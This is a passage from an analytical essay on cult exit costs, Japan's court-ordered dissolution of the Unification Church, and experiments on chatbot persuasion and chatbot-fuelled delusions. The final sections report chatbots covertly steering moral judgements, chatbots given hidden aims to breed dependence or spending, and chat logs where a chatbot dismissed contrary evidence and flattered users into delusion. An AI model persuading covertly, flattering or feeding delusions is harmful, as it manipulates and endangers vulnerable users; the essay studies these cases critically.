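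Saul Levine, the psychiatrist who doubted that deprogramming helped, also thought that most members would leave in time. According to the Kirkus review of his 1984 book *Radical Departures*, about 90 per cent of the young people who joined such groups came back. His nine case histories involve people aged 16 to 26, mostly from comfortable families, in groups as different as the Hare Krishnas, an Orthodox Jewish school in Jerusalem and a revolutionary cell in Italy. Levine saw joining as a rehearsal for growing up, in which a young person not ready to separate from her parents used the group as a substitute family and left when she felt able to live as an adult. Amy's early history fits this account well.

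If Levine was right, members left mainly because they no longer needed the group, whatever the leaders did to hold them. He also found that coming home could be very painful, so his cases do not show that leaving was easy. In the terms of the table, *a* had fallen so far that the members were willing to accept *x*. CREST similarly describes exit costs that build up over a member's time in a group but can be overcome. The 90 per cent figure refutes the claim that these groups hold nearly everybody for good. We can learn little from it about the remaining tenth, who might include both the happiest members and the most trapped.

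Children born into a group should find it harder to leave, because they can lose their parents by leaving and may never have known another life. Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* (2016) describes interviews by Nicole Shoenberger and Chris Grayburn with people who had grown up in new religions and left. The interviewees had found it much harder than converts did to get out and build new lives, and many had delayed leaving to avoid a break with their parents. Yet Barker found that most of the first children raised in the Unification Church left.

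Together, these findings suggest that high exit costs often delay a departure without preventing it. The interviews alone could not show this, because Shoenberger and Grayburn spoke only to people who had left, which excluded anyone the exit costs had kept in. Barker's finding avoids this problem because it covers the whole cohort. Her finding is hard to reconcile with Zablocki's statement that brainwashing "closes the trap for all but the most highly motivated individuals", unless growing up in the church differs from brainwashing. He could fairly say that it does, because a child has no earlier identity for the leaders to strip away, but his theory would then apply to fewer members than the word "cult" usually suggests.

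### When the group raises the cost

A person can reason well and still not have given binding consent. A shopkeeper who pays protection money has weighed his options correctly, but his payment is not evidence of consent, because the man collecting it created the danger. Similarly, a group could wrongly keep a member without impairing her judgement, by ensuring that she would lose too much if she left.

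A group can make leaving harder without acting like an extortionist. A firm that pays a pension after twenty years makes it expensive to resign after nineteen, but most people would say that an employee who stays for the pension has chosen to stay. The firm offers her something she would not otherwise have had, and she knows the terms. An extortionist threatens to break windows that the shopkeeper already owns. By this comparison, a group has done nothing wrong if a member would miss the singing and the sense of purpose. It is much more like the extortionist if its leaders take her savings, turn her against her family, or forbid her friends to speak to her after she leaves. Her friends might have been glad to keep in touch, so she loses them only because the leaders ordered it.

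Some consequences of leaving are hard to classify. If members sincerely believe that God damns people who leave, they may warn a doubter out of kindness, and she may be more frightened than any shopkeeper. As with the novice in the Molko case, it matters whether she knew about the consequences of leaving before she joined. Amy, for example, did not know that her yoga teachers had a guru.

A high exit cost also does not make a member's faith any less her own if she would stay without it. She may love a community whose leaders have made it nearly impossible to leave, just as a wife may be happily married in a country that forbids divorce. The leaders have wronged her by removing an exit she might need, but that is not why she loves the community. The woman in the table, however, stays in her fifth year only because leaving is so hard, so it would be misleading to call her compliance commitment.

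People who cannot leave often come to like where they are, or say they do, and a researcher may not be able to tell which by asking them. The best evidence is what they do when leaving becomes easier. Amy spent some months in prison, away from the movement, but she had nobody else to live with afterwards and went back. She left when she had a friend to leave with. The leaders used to break up attachments like this by sending people to different parts of the world.

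## Japan's dissolution of the Unification Church

Members find it harder to leave a group after giving it their savings, and in Japan such donations eventually led to the Unification Church losing its legal status. The courts examined how believers asked for money, what state donors were in when they gave it, and how much they lost. The courts did not try to settle whether members had freely chosen their faith.

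### From the shooting to the order

On 8 July 2022 a gunman killed Shinzo Abe, a former prime minister. The Tokyo High Court's dissolution decision of March 2026 recounts press reports that the suspect's mother had given the church at least 100 million yen (about $670,000 at 150 yen to the dollar) and gone bankrupt, and that the suspect held a grudge against the church and thought Abe was close to it.

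That December, parliament passed a law against the unfair solicitation of donations. It requires organisations that ask for money to take care not to suppress donors' free will, make it hard for them to decide properly, or leave them or their families struggling to support themselves. These duties concern the organisation's conduct, so it can breach them even if the donor never lost her free will.

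The education ministry, which supervises the larger religious bodies, questioned the church seven times, and its Agency for Cultural Affairs heard from more than 170 victims and other people. The church left some of the questions unanswered, and its president had to pay a fine. In the dispute over the fine, the Supreme Court of Japan (2025) decided a point on which the whole dissolution case depended. A court can dissolve a religious corporation only if the corporation has broken "laws and regulations" and clearly done substantial harm to public welfare. The church said that only crimes counted, but the Supreme Court held that civil wrongs count too.

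Three weeks later, on 25 March 2025, the Tokyo District Court ordered the church's dissolution. The Tokyo High Court upheld the order on 4 March 2026, which put it into effect, and the Supreme Court dismissed the church's last appeal on 22 June. Japanese courts had previously dissolved two religious corporations for breaking the law, one of them Aum Shinrikyo, whose members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Itoigawa (2025) explains in *Japanese court wary of future harm from Unification Church* that the leaders in both earlier cases were criminally responsible, whereas the order against the Unification Church was the first based on civil wrongs.

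### Asking for money

The ministry described three ways of getting donations. Believers approached people without saying which group they belonged to, taught them about original sin, and then told them they could get rid of it only by giving up their own or their relatives' property. They warned others that their family's bad karma would harm their children and grandchildren unless they donated or bought something. They also pressed people to donate no matter what they had to sacrifice.

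The Unification Church denied hiding its identity or frightening people with talk of their ancestors, but the High Court did not believe it. The United Church of Christ in Japan's statement on the dissolution order (2026) quotes the court's main finding that believers had concealed the Unification Church's name, stirred up fear about ancestors, and asked for money when people could not easily judge whether to give it. They had also solicited gifts so large that donors or their relatives would have trouble supporting themselves.

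Recruiters at Boonville had also hidden the church's name, but they needed weeks to turn a guest into a member, while a frightened person can sign away land in an afternoon. Fear for one's ancestors also makes it easier to keep asking for donations. If a sick husband recovers after a donation, the donation seems to have worked, and if he gets worse, the church can say another ancestor needs help.

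### Counting the victims

The courts and the ministry reached very different totals. Christian Today's Japanese edition (2025) gives the ministry's figures with and without settlements, and *Tokyo High Court Upholds Unification Church Dissolution Order* (Jiji Press, 2026) gives the High Court's.

| Basis of the count | People | Losses (yen) | Average per person (yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry, court judgments only | 169 | 2.2 billion | 13.0 million |
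| Ministry, including settlements | about 1,550 | 20.4 billion | 13.2 million |
| High Court | at least 506 | 7.4 billion | 14.6 million |

In its larger total, the ministry treats settlements as evidence of wrongdoing, although people also settle to end a dispute. The District Court accepted that the damage exceeded 20 billion yen, while the High Court put it at just over a third of that. By any of these estimates, the average loss was around $90,000.

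These figures don't show what share of donors the church wronged, because nobody counted the contented ones. The judges didn't need that count, since the church could not excuse harming some donors by pointing to others who were content. Barker, by contrast, had to count the guests who went home because she was testing whether a workshop was irresistible.

Takita claimed that most of the former members who sued the church in Japan had been through deprogramming, and relatives certainly confined some members, including Toru Goto. If Takita is right, there is reason to be cautious about those plaintiffs' accounts of their own state of mind. Their bank records are much less open to that doubt, which is one advantage of starting with the financial evidence.

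### A promise before a notary

A separate lawsuit, decided by the Supreme Court of Japan on 11 July 2024, shows most clearly how a Japanese court handles this kind of agreement. The donor, whom the judges called A, was born in 1929. She had lost a sister aged 11, her mother-in-law had killed herself, one of her daughters had divorced, and in 2005 her husband became seriously ill. Another daughter, who belonged to the church, had introduced her in 2004 to a believers' centre in Matsumoto. There she was taught that resentful spirits cause much illness and divorce, and that donations help free ancestors in hell from their resentment.

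Between 2005 and 2009, A gave the church 100.58 million yen in more than a dozen donations. From 2008 she also sold land for about 72.68 million yen. She gave 4.8 million of this to the church and deposited the rest with the local believers' association, which passed another 20.66 million to the church and paid her 30.46 million for living expenses and similar costs. By the end she was living partly on this allowance from her own money, while the people who paid it were asking her for more donations. Her gifts totaled about 126 million yen.

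In August 2015 A, by then a widow living alone, told her eldest daughter about the donations, then told a fellow believer that she had done so. That November another member, C, was worried that a son-in-law would demand the return of C's donations. The head of the association's women's group said that a document drawn up at a notary's office could prevent this. A heard about it from C and decided to get one too.

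Believers drove the two of them to the notary. A signed a promise, written by believers, never to seek her money back, in or out of court, even on the ground that somebody had deceived or threatened her. Afterwards, at the church, the head of the women's group questioned her while another believer filmed her confirming that she did not want a refund.

Six months later A was diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease and needed a guardian. She sued in March 2017, and her eldest daughter continued the case after A died in 2021. According to Jiji Press, the trial court found that A's judgement was normal when she made the promise. The Tokyo High Court also upheld the promise on 7 July 2022, the day before Abe's death. Two years later all five Supreme Court judges who heard the case disagreed with the High Court.

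### Why her signature did not bind her

The judges accepted that people may promise not to sue. But such a promise gives up a constitutional right, so a court must consider who made it, how they came to make it, and how much they stood to lose.

A was 86 and alone, and would soon be diagnosed with dementia. She was under the church's psychological influence, having followed its teachings for ten years, given it large sums and travelled to Korea many times for its rituals. The judges concluded that she would have had difficulty weighing the proposal calmly. Believers had arranged everything after learning that her daughter knew about the money. A received nothing in return for giving up any claim to more than 100 million yen. The promise was void because her difficulty in judging had been used to impose a large and one-sided loss on her.

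The decision depends on both her weakness and her loss. If the church had returned half her money in exchange for the promise, her weakness might not have been enough to invalidate it. A healthy businesswoman with a lawyer might have had to honor even a bad agreement.

The film is good evidence that A meant what she said that day, and the judges did not suggest she was pretending, but it does not show how she came to that view. In a commentary on the ruling, Hayashi, a practising lawyer, observes that the judges gave more weight to how her intention was formed than to the formal agreement. They even counted the filming as a sign that believers were in charge. That inference seems a little harsh on its own, since a careful lawyer might film an elderly client signing a will for honest reasons. Here, though, the questioner was the official who had suggested the document to C, and she was a defendant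 in the later lawsuit.

The strongest fact in the church's favor is that A decided for herself to get the document after hearing about C's. The judges passed over this too quickly when they said the agreement was made entirely on the believers' initiative. But others can exploit a decision even when a person makes it herself. A's agreement could be overridden without anyone disabling her ability to weigh alternatives. It was enough that she found weighing them difficult and that the church's followers used this, much as the nephew in the undue influence example used his aunt's isolation.

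The ruling leaves unclear how a court would treat a healthy donor of 50, because the judges considered A's age and illness together with the church's influence. She was not the only donor to sign such a promise. In another case, the Tokyo High Court revived a claim for 181.94 million yen that a lower court had dismissed because of an agreement made in June 2015.

### When nobody makes a threat

The Supreme Court also criticised how the High Court had judged the requests for money in A's case. The High Court had looked for a specific threat and found none. It had also found no proof that anyone had prevented A from deciding freely or that her gifts were excessive for her means. It concluded that the believers had done nothing unlawful.

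The Supreme Court said that solicitation is unlawful if, taken as a whole, it goes beyond what society accepts. Judges must consider all the circumstances together, including the donor's age, family troubles and finances, how she came to join, and where the money came from. Although A made her donations long before the 2022 law, the judges used the duties in that law to explain what ordinary tort law requires. They called her way of giving unusual but sent the question of whether the solicitation was unlawful back to the High Court.

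This approach takes account of what a donor already believes. If she has come to think that angry spirits made her husband ill, a request for money is enough to remind her of the threat, even if no one states it. A court that looks only for threatening words will miss solicitation that relies on fears the group taught her years earlier.

The judges also said that a religious group must not frighten a donor by telling her that harm will follow if she does not give. In the Molko case, Leal said that threats of divine punishment had kept her in the church, and Mosk held that such threats were protected speech. The two positions are closer than they look, because Leal wanted damages for a belief that had made her stay, whereas A wanted her money back, and Mosk let Molko try to recover his gift too.

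### Did the courts rely on mind control?

The Supreme Court did not rely on a theory of mind control in either case. In 2024 the judges wrote of psychological influence, but they supported this with A's age, her history with the church and the one-sided terms, and did not mention any technique that would have worked on other people. The June 2026 decision deals with unlawful solicitation, losses and the church's organisation, and does not explain how believers changed donors' minds.

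In its dissolution decision, the Tokyo High Court found that believers had restricted people's free will. The French lawyer Patricia Duval calls this mind-control theory, according to a summary in UPF News Okayama, a newsletter sympathetic to the church. She points out that Italy's Constitutional Court struck down a crime of psychological subjection in 1981 because it had no objective standard, and that the European Court of Human Rights found no scientific definition of mind control in 2010. In *The Tokyo High Court Unification Church Decision*, Introvigne likewise thinks the case rested mainly on alleged manipulation, and he doubts there was enough evidence of it.

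The High Court did make a claim about donors' minds, but it was modest, and the judges tied it to particular acts, such as hiding the church's name and frightening people about their ancestors. A judge who finds that fear made it hard for someone to decide need not believe that the same words would overcome everyone. Singer wanted to tell juries that a programme of influence had taken away a person's will, which is much harder to prove.

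A better objection is that the judges drew conclusions about hundreds of donors without examining each of them. Sekai Nippo reported that the church's lawyer, Nobuya Fukumoto, argued on his law firm's website that the High Court had inferred unlawful conduct when it should have required evidence of it. The objection is strongest against the ministry's total, which relied heavily on settlements, and much weaker against the cases in which a court had already heard the evidence and awarded damages.

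### Donation targets

To dissolve the church, the courts also had to attribute the believers' acts to the organisation. The church said that members of a separate believers' association had done the soliciting, and that no senior officer had taken part. *Unification Church Dissolution in Japan*, published by Bitter Winter, a magazine that defends new religions, concedes that a company called Happy World used "aggressive and objectionable practices" to sell marble vases and miniature pagodas, but disputes that these were the church's acts.

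In its decision of 22 June 2026, the Supreme Court cited the church's donation targets. The founder and others held that Japanese believers should support other countries financially, even if doing so strained them. The church therefore set targets that believers could not reach by acceptable methods, and believers continually solicited money unlawfully from 1973 to 2022.

This is the strongest part of the case for dissolution, and it doesn't depend on any view of how persuasion works. A haulage firm that sets schedules drivers can meet only by speeding is responsible for the speeding, even if its handbook forbids it.

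In 2009, after police searched a company whose staff had bullied passers-by into buying personal seals, the church told its leaders not to link donations to ancestral karma. They were also to respect believers' free will, keep donations within believers' means and make clear that the money was for the church. But the High Court found that senior officials kept the donation budget at its old level, partly to fund the headquarters in South Korea, and that donors' losses stayed about the same. In the judges' view, the church had concentrated on reducing the number of lawsuits.

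### The case against dissolution

The church replied that it had changed. It said only two final judgments had found unlawful conduct in cases arising after the 2009 instructions, and that the last payment in either case was in 2014. Introvigne argues that it makes little sense to dissolve a church in 2026 for practices it had largely given up 17 years earlier.

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of whether the church has changed how it asks for money. Donors may take years to object, and A sued twelve years after her first large gifts. The church can also reduce lawsuits by collecting promises not to sue, like the one A signed, without changing how it asks for money. Nobody has published the number of donors who signed one, so it is unclear how much of the decline in lawsuits these promises explain.

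The evidence of improper solicitation is weaker for the period after Abe's death. Duval's *Unification Church Japan's Dissolution Order and International Law* quotes the High Court's statement that the evidence did not clearly establish any lawsuit over improper solicitation since then. The church had also cut its donation budget. The judges still saw a risk, because the church did not accept that it was the root cause of the problem and might raise the budget again. They thought recommendations or sanctions under the 2022 law would not change this, and the Supreme Court agreed.

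Duval calls this speculation. She has a point, since a church that sincerely believes it is innocent could satisfy the judges only by confessing. But the judges also relied on the church's conduct. It had promised reform in 2009 and then kept the targets that made reform unlikely.

Other critics say the standard was too vague. Bitter Winter's *Public Welfare and Religious Liberty in Japan* argues that a court cannot restrict religion on the basis of unwritten "social norms", because international law requires limits that people can foresee. This would be a serious problem if the church had first learned of the standard from the 2024 judgment. But its own 2009 instructions covered free will, talk of ancestors and gifts beyond a believer's means, so it could hardly have been surprised that a court objected to the same things.

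Introvigne adds that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty Japan has ratified, does not allow a state to limit religion for "public welfare". The Supreme Court decided the appeal under Japan's constitution and did not discuss the treaty. Duval also cites a 2023 finding by the UN Human Rights Committee that Russia had violated believers' rights by dissolving a local Jehovah's Witnesses association. Russia's grounds were that the association had stored and distributed a few copies of banned publications, which is very different from the decades of financial harm in the Japanese case.

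The church also complained that the High Court had heard its appeal in private. The Supreme Court replied that a dissolution case does not decide a dispute over private rights, so the constitution does not require a public hearing. That answers the legal point, but open hearings would have let outsiders judge the evidence about the donors.

The Supreme Court's main answer to the religious freedom objection was that dissolution removes the church's legal personality but does not forbid anyone to believe or worship. The group may continue as an unincorporated association, without its tax benefits. The judges acknowledged that dissolution might make it harder for members to practise their religion, but called this effect indirect and held that dissolution was "necessary and unavoidable".

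The effect may be indirect, but it is not trivial, because liquidation can include selling the halls where members worship. If the halls are sold, members who are glad they donated will lose them too. Kyodo (2026) reported after the June decision that the liquidation continues so that the church's assets can compensate people harmed by large donations. On 2 July the Agency for Cultural Affairs (2026) sent the decision to the prefectures, which supervise smaller religious corporations.

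## Experiments on persuasion by chatbots

In these experiments, researchers randomly assign some people to a chatbot that tries to change their minds and others to one that makes small talk, then compare the two groups. Nobody was ever randomly assigned to attend a Unification workshop, so in this respect the trials are better evidence than anything Barker or Galanter could collect. However, most of the conversations last less than 15 minutes.

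### Eight scenes in Hong Kong

One small trial concerned moral judgements, which people might be expected to hold more firmly than opinions about tax. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong for *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Each participant read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor work, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After each scene, they rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment the person deserved. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the scene again.

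In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Its instructions described it as a neutral ethics coach and told it never to reveal which way it was steering. In the four control rounds, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated the scenes again after 14 to 16 days.

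| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the intended direction, by half a point towards leniency and by a point and a quarter towards strictness. The effect on punishment was weak and inconsistent.

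For example, an imaginary participant rates the manager 7, the teacher 8, a judge who takes a friend's case 6, and a father who makes his son become a pilot 3. The chatbot therefore argues for leniency about the first three and for strictness about the father. Afterwards she rates them 6, 8, 6 and 4, moving one step on the manager and one on the father. Teng and colleagues' persuasion index divides each move in the intended direction by the first rating. She scores 1/7, or 0.14, for the manager, 1/3, or 0.33, for the father, and zero for the other two, which gives an average of 0.12 over the four scenes. The real participants averaged slightly less, at 0.087.

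The paper also reports Cohen's *d*, which is the average change divided by a measure of how much the scores vary. By convention 0.8 is large, and the half-point fall towards leniency has a *d* of 0.83. But a large *d* can go with a small change of opinion, and this one is high partly because the first ratings were so alike. Their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was only 0.69 points, since each person's score was the average of her ratings for scenes she had already placed above 5. If the standard deviation had been 2 points, the same fall would have given a *d* of about 0.25.

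### Drift towards the middle

Someone who gives an unusually high rating once will tend to give a lower one next time, even if nobody argues with her. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is a particular problem in this trial because the chatbot nearly always argued towards the middle of the scale, so this effect looks like persuasion.

Teng and colleagues checked for drift using small-talk scenes that had started on the same side of the scale. Ratings of those scenes had not moved just after the chat, so the immediate effect looks real. Two weeks later, the high ratings among them had fallen on their own, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about level, so the gap between the two had narrowed. Some of the effect may well have lasted, but the paper's claim that it grew stronger does not account for this drift.

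It is also unclear whether the chatbot's arguments caused the shift. Nobody discussed the scene in the control rounds, so the shift may have come from spending five minutes thinking about a manager and his relative, which could soften an extreme judgement whichever side the other speaker takes. Having the chatbot argue some people away from the middle would have helped to settle this.

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the steering, but people can like a speaker while knowing that he is trying to steer them. It would have been better to ask participants what they thought the chatbot's purpose was.

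### What made chatbots more persuasive

The largest trials avoid most of these problems. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by about 12 points compared with a control group.

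The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them more persuasive:

| Change | Extra movement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
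| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would shift opinion. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least twelve possible replies and sent the one the second model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot.

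The gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. The researchers checked 466,769 factual claims and rated 81 per cent of them as accurate. When they told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 16 points, and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition.

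The models did not seem to persuade people by lying. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. Choosing replies for their persuasiveness also made the open models slightly less accurate, although nobody had told them to deceive. Similarly, the Unification Church's donation targets in Japan encouraged conduct that its own instructions forbade.

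### Chatbots against people

Cult recruiters are people, so it matters whether chatbots are more persuasive than people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to take a quiz while either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a chat window to push them towards one of two answers, sometimes the wrong one. Quiz takers chose the suggested answer 67.5 per cent of the time with Claude and 59.9 per cent of the time with a human. When the suggested answer was wrong, they chose it 46 and 35 per cent of the time, respectively.

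The human persuaders in that study were ordinary online participants who earned a bonus for succeeding, although *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes them as professional debaters. A later trial, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues, were each paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

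The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the chatbots moved it by 4.6 points more. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the chatbot and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. After this coaching, they were still 4.1 points behind.

The chatbots lost their advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made them write short replies at human speed. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a chatbot produced 294 words in under a second. The chatbots' advantage came from how much they could say. These were typed conversations with strangers, and nobody has shown that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a friend talking in person.

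### Signing, giving and forgetting

Changing a rating takes almost no effort, so some researchers have measured what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

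Telling the chatbot to supply facts about the issue was the best way to change opinions, or nearly the best, but the worst way to get petition signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. The people who already supported the cause probably needed prompting to act more than they needed their minds changed. Barker had similarly found that the people who joined the Unification Church tended to be idealists before they met it.

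In the study that tested debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also compared a chatbot with 18 professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence more than small talk did, and the chatbot by about 21 pence more.

These effects faded. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and found no detectable effect on how much they donated. The effect on political opinions faded slightly less. Five to ten months after the conversation, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 political trials, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

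A change that fades may still have been sincere, as with Schein's released prisoners. After the chat, these participants went back to friends who had heard none of the arguments.

### Facts, tailoring and trust

The best-supported explanation of how chatbots change opinions is that they make many factual claims. In the debater study, chatbots made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across all the human and chatbot groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. That figure is a correlation across a handful of groups, and people might be responding to something else that goes with making many claims.

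Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran a more direct test in *Just the Facts*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had a chatbot argue against it, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The ordinary version lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100. When the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Shortening the replies or presenting the conversation as a debate made no detectable difference.

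Tailoring a chatbot's messages to someone's age, politics and other personal details seems to matter less than people feared. It added less than half a point in the 2025 political trials. But answering the reasons a person has just given is also tailoring, and Costello and colleagues included it in nearly all their conditions. Even a single message written to answer the participant's own reasons had about 79 per cent of the full conversation's effect.

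People may also let their guard down because they don't suspect a chatbot of wanting anything. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, in which people thought chatbots were less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them. If this explained most of the effect, telling people the chatbot's aim should have removed most of it. Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds, and belief still fell by 9.1 points. However, their experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, so it could have missed a small effect of the warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports trials in which a general warning before the conversation gave some protection.

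### Persuasion or manipulation

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) draws on philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's beliefs, desires or emotions and steers her away from rational thinking. Persuasion, by contrast, openly argues for a position that she can judge on its merits.

It is harder to say which of these the chatbots in the trials were doing. Costello and colleagues think theirs worked mainly by giving people relevant and well-reasoned evidence, which would make it rational persuasion. The debater study casts doubt on whether this is true in general. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. A chatbot gave them some 1,900 words in about a quarter of an hour, in six or seven replies at 294 words a reply. That meant a new factual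 claim every 20 to 25 seconds, which is faster than anyone can check them. A participant might reasonably decide that a case with so much apparent support is probably right, or might just be overwhelmed.

Hidden aims also don't neatly separate persuasion from manipulation. The ethics coach in Hong Kong hid its purpose, so by this definition it was at least partly manipulative. Yet its instructions told it to raise considerations such as motive, harm and proportion, which a fair-minded friend might raise too. Perhaps it would have been just as persuasive if it had announced its purpose, since the chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories was nearly as persuasive when it did so. Outside an experiment, hiding the purpose would still have wronged the participants, because people are entitled to know when somebody is trying to change their morals. Molko had a similar complaint about his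 first twelve days with the Unification Church.

One also cannot recognise manipulation by how well it works, because it can fail to change someone's mind, while an honest argument can change it completely. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice, on matters such as loneliness or whether to start investing. Some of the chatbots had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on them or getting her to spend money. Existing methods for detecting manipulative tactics did not predict how far people's beliefs moved.

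### What a changed average leaves open

Random assignment makes it possible to estimate how many people would have changed without the influence, which the workshop studies did not show. Among people in the second conspiracy experiment who had leaned towards believing the theory, 23 per cent of those who discussed it with the chatbot ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5 per cent of those who talked about something else. Discussing the theory therefore accounted for nearly all the reversals in the first group.

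This does not show that the chatbot overrode anyone's judgement. Like Barker's totals, an average is consistent with very different accounts of what happened to each person. Opinion moves by 12 points on average if everyone moves by 12, but also if one person in five moves by 60 and the rest do not move. Even a list of every individual change would not show whether someone who moved by 60 points had weighed the arguments or given up trying to weigh them.

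The conspiracy experiments provide some evidence that people were weighing the chatbot's reasons. The chatbot lost most of its persuasive effect without evidence and argument, and people who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their beliefs more. A chatbot that disabled people's judgement would probably not depend so heavily on giving them reasons. These results are weaker evidence about a chatbot that gives false reasons, because respecting evidence also makes a person vulnerable to convincing false evidence.

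The trials also tested influence only under mild conditions. Researchers paid the participants for their time, and many could end the conversation after two exchanges. Nobody risked losing a family or a faith, or more than a pound, so the participants did not face the kind of loss that kept Amy from leaving. People who dislike arguing with chatbots presumably did not volunteer. The participants could also read other opinions as soon as they had finished, while a guest at Boonville spent days with affectionate hosts who kept such opinions out.

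Longer contact might make a chatbot more or less influential. In the quiz study, people followed Claude's suggestions less as the questions went on, which did not happen with human persuaders. Claude had pushed wrong answers as well as right ones, and people seem to have learned not to rely on it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), reports the opposite result from a warmer kind of conversation. Participants were assigned to talk to either a chatbot or a human stranger for five minutes about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70 per cent of those who talked to the chatbot wanted a chatbot next time, compared with 46 per cent of those who talked to the stranger.

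Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day. Participants' preferences for discussing personal matters shifted towards AI and away from people, but only when the daily conversations were personal. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial compares conversation topics and cannot show how preferences would have changed over the same period without a chatbot.

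In the five-minute experiments, the chatbot was told to be supportive and empathetic, but it was not told to win anyone over. Still, a company gains when users come back, so a growing preference for its product is a small example of cultivated commitment. It may also be a sensible choice, like going back to a café where the staff were kind. The preference would be more worrying if users gradually stopped talking to anyone who might disagree with the chatbot. A daily five-minute chat is a poor test of that compared with the long conversations in which some users have become deluded.

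## Users drawn into delusions by long chatbot conversations

Trying to make people deluded in an experiment would be unethical, so researchers rely on chats that users handed over after becoming deluded, or on relatives' accounts of what happened. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change when the evidence goes against it. Journalists often call these cases "AI psychosis", and so does the American Psychological Association's magazine, in quotation marks. Psychosis usually also involves hallucinations or disorganised thought, so some researchers prefer the broader term "AI delusions", which names a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

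### From conversation to conviction

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who talked with a chatbot about whether AI systems could be conscious, and came to believe that somebody was tormenting this one. The user still listened to other people, and showed the chatbot articles and accounts from personal contacts that counted against the idea. The chatbot dismissed them, then persuaded the user that it was dangerous to have discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress".

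The leaders of Amy's movement cut people off from their friends, but this user still heard friends' views. Those views lost their influence because the user let the chatbot judge them. To someone who believes in a cover-up, even a sceptical article can look like part of it.

Another user asked a chatbot about physics, received a wrong explanation, and concluded from it that they had invented a way to see into the future. When the user decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot responded with flattery. A physicist could probably have corrected the explanation in minutes, but a user who thinks the chatbot knows physics may see no need to ask one.

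A third user wanted help with a screenplay, grew attached to a recurring character, and had the chatbot play the part. The user fell in love after the chatbot wrote love letters. In the worst case, a user believed that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide, and that its employees therefore had to die. This user professed love for the chatbot and died by suicide while exchanging messages with it.

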